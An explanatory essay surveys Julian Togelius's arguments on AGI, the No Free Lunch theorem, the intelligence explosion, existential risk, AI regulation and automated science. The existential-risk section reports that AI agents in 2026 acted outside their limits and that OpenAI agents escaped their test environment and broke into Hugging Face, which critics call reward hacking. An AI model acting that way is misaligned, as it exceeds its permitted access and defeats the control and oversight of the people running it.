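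The book's main claim is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a confused idea, largely because nobody knows what either "intelligence" or "generality" means. Togelius explains key AI methods in simple terms, including large language models, and stresses that each has strengths and weaknesses. When the book came out, he thought the field was far from building a single system that could do everything that seems to need intelligence. He also discusses what further progress could mean for society and draws on science fiction for contrasting pictures of AGI. Togelius calls himself an optimist who favours open access to knowledge and technology, and he hoped the book would make people less afraid of AI.

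Some people wondered why Togelius, who had written a book called *Artificial General Intelligence*, was telling everyone to stop using the term. He answered them in the January 2025 essay. A month later, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) made a similar case in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, arguing that talk of AGI makes it harder for the field to choose good goals, partly because it creates an illusion of consensus. They were concerned with how researchers set their aims, while Togelius was more concerned with public debate.

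### The case against the term

The most ambitious meaning of AGI is a system that can solve every possible problem within a fixed time. Togelius says that the No Free Lunch theorem makes this impossible. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the theorem for search and optimisation in 1997. It assumes a finite set of candidate solutions and a finite set of possible scores. A problem is a function *f* that gives each candidate a score. An algorithm tests candidates one at a time, never repeating one, and can use the scores so far to choose the next. For any two algorithms *a*₁ and *a*₂, any number of tests *m* and any sequence of *m* scores *d*,

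Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

where both sums run over every possible function *f*. In words, no algorithm does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, and even random guessing does equally well.

To see why, suppose three candidates, A, B and C, can each score 0 or 1, which makes eight possible problems. If an algorithm tests A and gets a 1, four of those problems remain possible. B scores 1 in two of them, and so does C, so the result doesn't help the algorithm choose which to test next.

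Togelius is right that no system could solve everything in a fixed time, because an algorithm without time to test every candidate solution will miss the best one in some problems. Strictly speaking, a theorem about averages does not show that a system must fail at something.

But the theorem gives every function equal weight, and almost all of those functions assign scores without any pattern. Real problems do have patterns. In a well-encoded game level, for example, a small change usually makes a small difference to the score. An algorithm that exploits such regularities can do better than others across a wide range of real problems. Togelius partly anticipates this reply, since he also doubts that the space of all possible problems has much to do with the ones people care about. The theorem therefore rules out an AGI that outperforms other algorithms on average across all possible problems,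 but defenders of AGI don't need one that does.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on artificial superintelligence (ASI), starts from Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as average performance, which Togelius had drawn on for his games competition. The average gives more weight to simpler tasks (those that a shorter program can describe), so the theorem does not apply. In his 2020 essay on superintelligence, Togelius had complained that the definition is precise but useless in practice, because nobody can compute the score, and that people would score rather low on it.

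Genewein and colleagues use it to justify treating intelligence as a continuum, without trying to compute it. On this continuum, AGI is roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, with no exact threshold. Togelius has relied on a similar idea. In a 2022 note on his research, he rejected "truly general" intelligence but said he wanted to create considerably *more* general AI, which makes sense only if generality comes in degrees.

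He also objects to using people as the standard, because human abilities are a "motley bunch" that suit a particular way of life. People are unmatched at language, but some birds in the crow family remember locations better over long periods, and chimpanzees do better on some tests of short-term memory. A list of human abilities would also raise questions, such as whether making a carbonara or being a good friend counts as thinking. In August 2023, Togelius considered whether intelligence is more like mass, speed, colour, area or funniness. People agree that some jokes are funnier than others, but if the funniest joke you know scores 10, it is hard to imagine one that scores 100. He admitted he was confused, and concluded only that people should not assume intelligence is a single quantity without an upper limit.

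A battery of tests could avoid that assumption by measuring several abilities separately. Psychology's dominant theory of human intelligence distinguishes about ten. Togelius complains that psychologists' measures of general intelligence would give a different result if the tests were different, and this applies to a battery too. But a published battery would at least let people argue about the same result. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, whom Togelius credits with the term AGI, co-wrote a paper that grades systems by performance and generality. Togelius respects this work, but he thinks people should stop using the term if even Legg finds AGI so hard to define.

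Togelius considers an economic definition of AGI the most defensible. Under it, AGI could do about 90% of economically important tasks, excluding those that involve handling physical objects. It would need little instruction, and its speed, cost and quality would compete with those of an average professional. Togelius still calls this definition "irredeemably broken", because technology changes which tasks are valuable. Copying books by hand was skilled work for monks until the printing press, and spellchecking is no longer a job. He says the definition, taken literally, implies that civilisation has already reached AGI several times.

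An obvious repair is to tie the definition to a date, so that AGI means a system that can do 90% of the tasks that were valuable in January 2025. Togelius accepts that this defines something, but says AGI would then mean something else a year later. He expected such a famous concept to be "a little less ephemeral". His criticism is fair if someone updates the list of tasks every year, but not if the list stays fixed, because whether a system can do the work of January 2025 does not depend on what people do for a living in 2030.

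Genewein and colleagues compare AI with humans at a fixed level of technology, because better technology also makes people more capable. They compare AGI with today's humans. Their superintelligence would have to outperform tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology.

A definition of AGI based on a fixed list of work cannot show whether people will find new work once machines do the existing work, which is what many people want to know when they ask about AGI. A definition that included all future work would cover this, but Togelius points out that nobody could test it without waiting decades.

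Whether or not these arguments are right, Togelius wants people who talk about AGI to name the particular abilities they have in mind and what those abilities would affect. Otherwise, when someone predicts AGI by a certain date, one listener may imagine a robot and another a godlike being, while the speaker may only mean a language model that writes very good code.

### The intelligence explosion

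In an intelligence explosion, an AI would improve itself, get better at doing so, and become vastly more capable in a short time. In his 2020 essay, Togelius compared debates about this idea to medieval arguments about how angels occupy space. To treat the idea as favourably as possible, he defined intelligence as whatever is needed to make AI, then described what making AI requires. TensorFlow, a software library for neural networks, had 2.5 million lines of code, and the core of the Linux operating system had 28 million, written by around 14,000 developers. Only a few companies could make modern processors, and they relied on specialised suppliers and on minerals from a few known deposits.

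By that definition, the intelligent agent is the whole of civilisation, which has long used better tools to build better tools. Togelius admitted that the definition is silly, but said nobody has a better one. He also argued that, whatever the definition, there is almost certainly a limit to what can be achieved by improving only one of an AI system's many layers, which include its chips, operating system and neural network.

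The strongest recent case for an intelligence explosion does not need a definition of intelligence either. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask how much AI research AI can do in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They report Anthropic's figures for its own work. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

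The proposed explosion works through software. AI systems act as extra researchers and find ways to make AI more capable and efficient, so the same computers can run a larger and better workforce. Meanwhile, new advances become harder to find. A number called *r*, the returns to research effort, describes the balance between these two effects. After full automation, progress fades if *r* is below 1, stays steady if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

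Computing power may well be another obstacle to an intelligence explosion, because researchers need it to test their ideas. If experiments require proportionally more of it as the largest models grow, software alone probably cannot cause an explosion, and the evidence on this is mixed. Togelius's point about layers therefore remains a serious objection. However, his 2020 picture of AI systems that could do little more for their own development than adjust some of their parameters is now out of date.

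He has not changed his conclusion. On 4 November 2026, he and five co-authors replied to Chan and colleagues in Tech Policy Press. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) say in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* that progress could stall over hardware, data, model design or a missing discovery in cognitive science. They add that no one has a roadmap to AGI, and ask why machines should be expected to work out how to build something more intelligent than people when people cannot. They conclude that any rational estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe "should be minuscule".

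These are good reasons to distrust a confident forecast, but they do not justify such a low probability. Nobody can be sure that the bottlenecks will hold without knowing where they are. The article also says that Chan and colleagues predict full automation of AI research by 2028, but they say only that the possibility deserves to be taken seriously. Machines can also surpass their makers. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) notes that within a year, AI went from never beating a professional Go player to never losing to one. Go has a clear winner, which makes it easier to learn than most research, but many tasks in AI research also have clear measures of success.

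The article is also hard to reconcile with his book. If AGI has no usable meaning, no one can say how far off it is. His co-authors may not share his view of the term.

### Existential risk

In April 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, Togelius published *Is Elden Ring an existential risk to humanity?* An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Elden Ring is a violent fantasy video game that takes up about 50 gigabytes. Nobody understands all of its code, and it can write to a player's hard drive and communicate over the internet. No one fears that it will kill everybody, so Togelius asked why anyone should fear other software merely because it is called AI.

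Togelius expected the answer that the danger comes from future intelligent systems. In his view, this answer misuses the word "intelligence". Someone observes that a system has one property, argues that a different property would be dangerous, and calls both intelligence. Without the word, a believer would have to explain which systems can improve themselves and by how much, which want anything, and how one of them could take over the world. Togelius doubted that intelligence alone would be enough to do that. Someone who thought ten times faster than the smartest person you know, with ten times the memory, would probably be a very good programmer but would not rule the world, because "That's not how society works".

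This challenge is useful because it exposes weak arguments, but people who worry about extinction can answer it at least in part. Bensinger and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the danger, describe systems that surpass people in economic, scientific and military abilities. They argue that such systems would very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones. Each step is open to dispute, and Togelius compares arguments of this kind to attempts to prove that God exists by listing God's properties. Still, banning a word does not settle the disagreement, which is then about what future machines will do.

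His essay also relied on what software could do at the time. He wrote that he knew of no AI system that had goals, could modify itself and could spread over the internet, except in ways that were also true of the video game Elden Ring. In 2026, AI agents at leading companies repeatedly acted outside the limits set for them, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

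Hattiangadi and colleagues deny that those agents "went rogue", because language models have no intentions and cannot be held responsible. They call what happened reward hacking, which means completing a task in a way the designers did not intend, and say even a Roomba vacuum cleaner can do it. They blame OpenAI for training its models to be persistent, removing many safeguards and leaving them to run for weeks with too little supervision. They may be right, but a system can do damage without intentions. Chan and colleagues cite the same break-in as evidence that more capable systems could escape their operators' control. The incident makes the comparison with a video game much less convincing, though it does not show that extinction is likely.

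Hattiangadi and colleagues think the race to build AGI is the greater danger because of its effect on the climate. They expect AI to use 3% of the world's energy by 2030, with fossil fuels meeting most of the extra demand. Togelius had written in 2023 that global warming, pandemics and nuclear war are concrete threats, unlike AI doom.

### Regulation and personal computers

In *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms* (November 2023), Togelius asked what it would take to regulate AI models effectively if they really were a threat. Nuclear treaties work because building a bomb requires uranium, special centrifuges, billions of dollars and thousands of people, all of which are fairly easy to track. AI, by contrast, mostly relies on large numbers of simple calculations that any computer can do.

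Togelius argued that developers could get around a law restricting models above a certain size by linking many small models or spreading the work over many machines. If the law banned a particular method, researchers would find another that did the same job. To keep up, the authorities would have to monitor what everyone does on their own computers and phones, which he called "draconian and an absolute nightmare". He proposed that freedom of speech should include freedom to compute, and that governments should ban any attempt to regulate large models. They could still regulate products, such as software for credit scoring or cancer diagnosis.

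In 2025, California and New York passed laws that place duties on large developers of advanced models without requiring anyone to monitor personal computers. Lawmakers can focus on these developers because the most powerful models are still very expensive to build. Togelius (2025) himself wrote in *Making AI Political* that December that only a handful of companies in the United States and China develop them. His claim that effective regulation would mean mass surveillance therefore looks wrong for now, at least if a law aims only to make those companies more careful and more open about risks. Chan and colleagues would go further, with outside auditors at some companies and closer oversight of data centres, but that would not involve home computers either.

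The argument could become stronger again as costs fall. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a given AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. A government that wanted to prevent anyone from ever having a dangerous ability would eventually face the problem Togelius described. Rules for the largest developers could only delay the spread of that ability, giving people time to prepare defences.

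In *Making AI Political*, Togelius calls the concentration of power one of the most obvious political issues with AI, and suggests that governments could require companies to release strong models for anyone to download and modify. Under a milder version, government, safety-critical work and publicly funded activities could use only open models that independent organisations have analysed. He also wants laws that keep qualified people in charge of important decisions, hold them responsible for the results and perhaps require them to have a licence.

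Compulsory release would itself be a form of regulation of large models, and in 2023 he had wanted to ban such regulation. But both positions come from a dislike of concentrated power, and he lists the 2023 essay as further reading. He also discusses "loss of control", meaning that AI systems run important parts of society without effective human oversight, which arguably already happens in some financial markets. He doesn't say there that he has changed his mind about extinction.

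Togelius considers work the biggest issue. He still thinks new jobs will most likely replace the old ones, as they have before, but he now asks whether society should bet on it. The new jobs might also be less fulfilling, and he believes most people want to feel that others depend on their skills.

### Automating research

In early December 2025, at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, Togelius listened to a panel discuss replacing people at every stage of science. He stood up and told the speakers that what they were doing was evil. In *Please, don't automate science!*, he objects to automation that leaves people with nothing useful to contribute, because he considers adding to human knowledge the most meaningful thing they can do. He does not object to AI that helps scientists, and he works on such methods himself.

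One panellist asked whether he would put the joy of research ahead of a cure for cancer. He answered that people will cure cancer eventually, and that curing it sooner would not be worth giving up science for ever. That position is hard to defend to someone who has cancer now, and he writes little in the essay about the people who would die in the meantime. Others told him that full automation was absurd or far away. He hoped they were right but saw no harm in discussing it early. His concern about automating science is consistent with his doubts about an intelligence explosion, because machines could make scientists redundant without becoming superintelligent or dangerous.

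Togelius had voiced a similar worry about people relying too much on AI after AI researchers won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry in 2024. He warned that scientists might choose easy AI-supported simulations over difficult fundamental work, according to NYU's *The AI Nobel Prizes could change the focus of research*. In NYU's *AGI's ETA*, he says that a machine takeover is a smaller risk than a society handing over so much of its thinking that it leaves "very little room for human excellence".

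By March 2026, AI programs could write complete papers that looked like real science to experts in many fields. In *Saving peer review from AI slop requires getting rid of anonymous submissions*, Togelius (2026) would still allow AI in research, but he wants a person to write the whole text of at least one version, check the final version and take responsibility for it by name. Journals and conferences would therefore stop hiding authors' names from reviewers, and would normally name the reviewers too. He would keep anonymity as an option for reviews because it lets an unknown student criticise a powerful professor.

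On 10 November 2026, Togelius wrote that AI agents had been mediocre at coding and terrible at mathematics two years earlier, but were now "in some senses, superhuman" at both. This is consistent with an article he had co-written six days before, which said that being able to write and debug code is far from enough for AGI. In the same post, he advised young researchers against handing agents as much of their work as possible. He noted that his own students all have access to the same AI tools, yet some barely pass while others repeatedly excel, and that the best work typically comes from those who understand it best.
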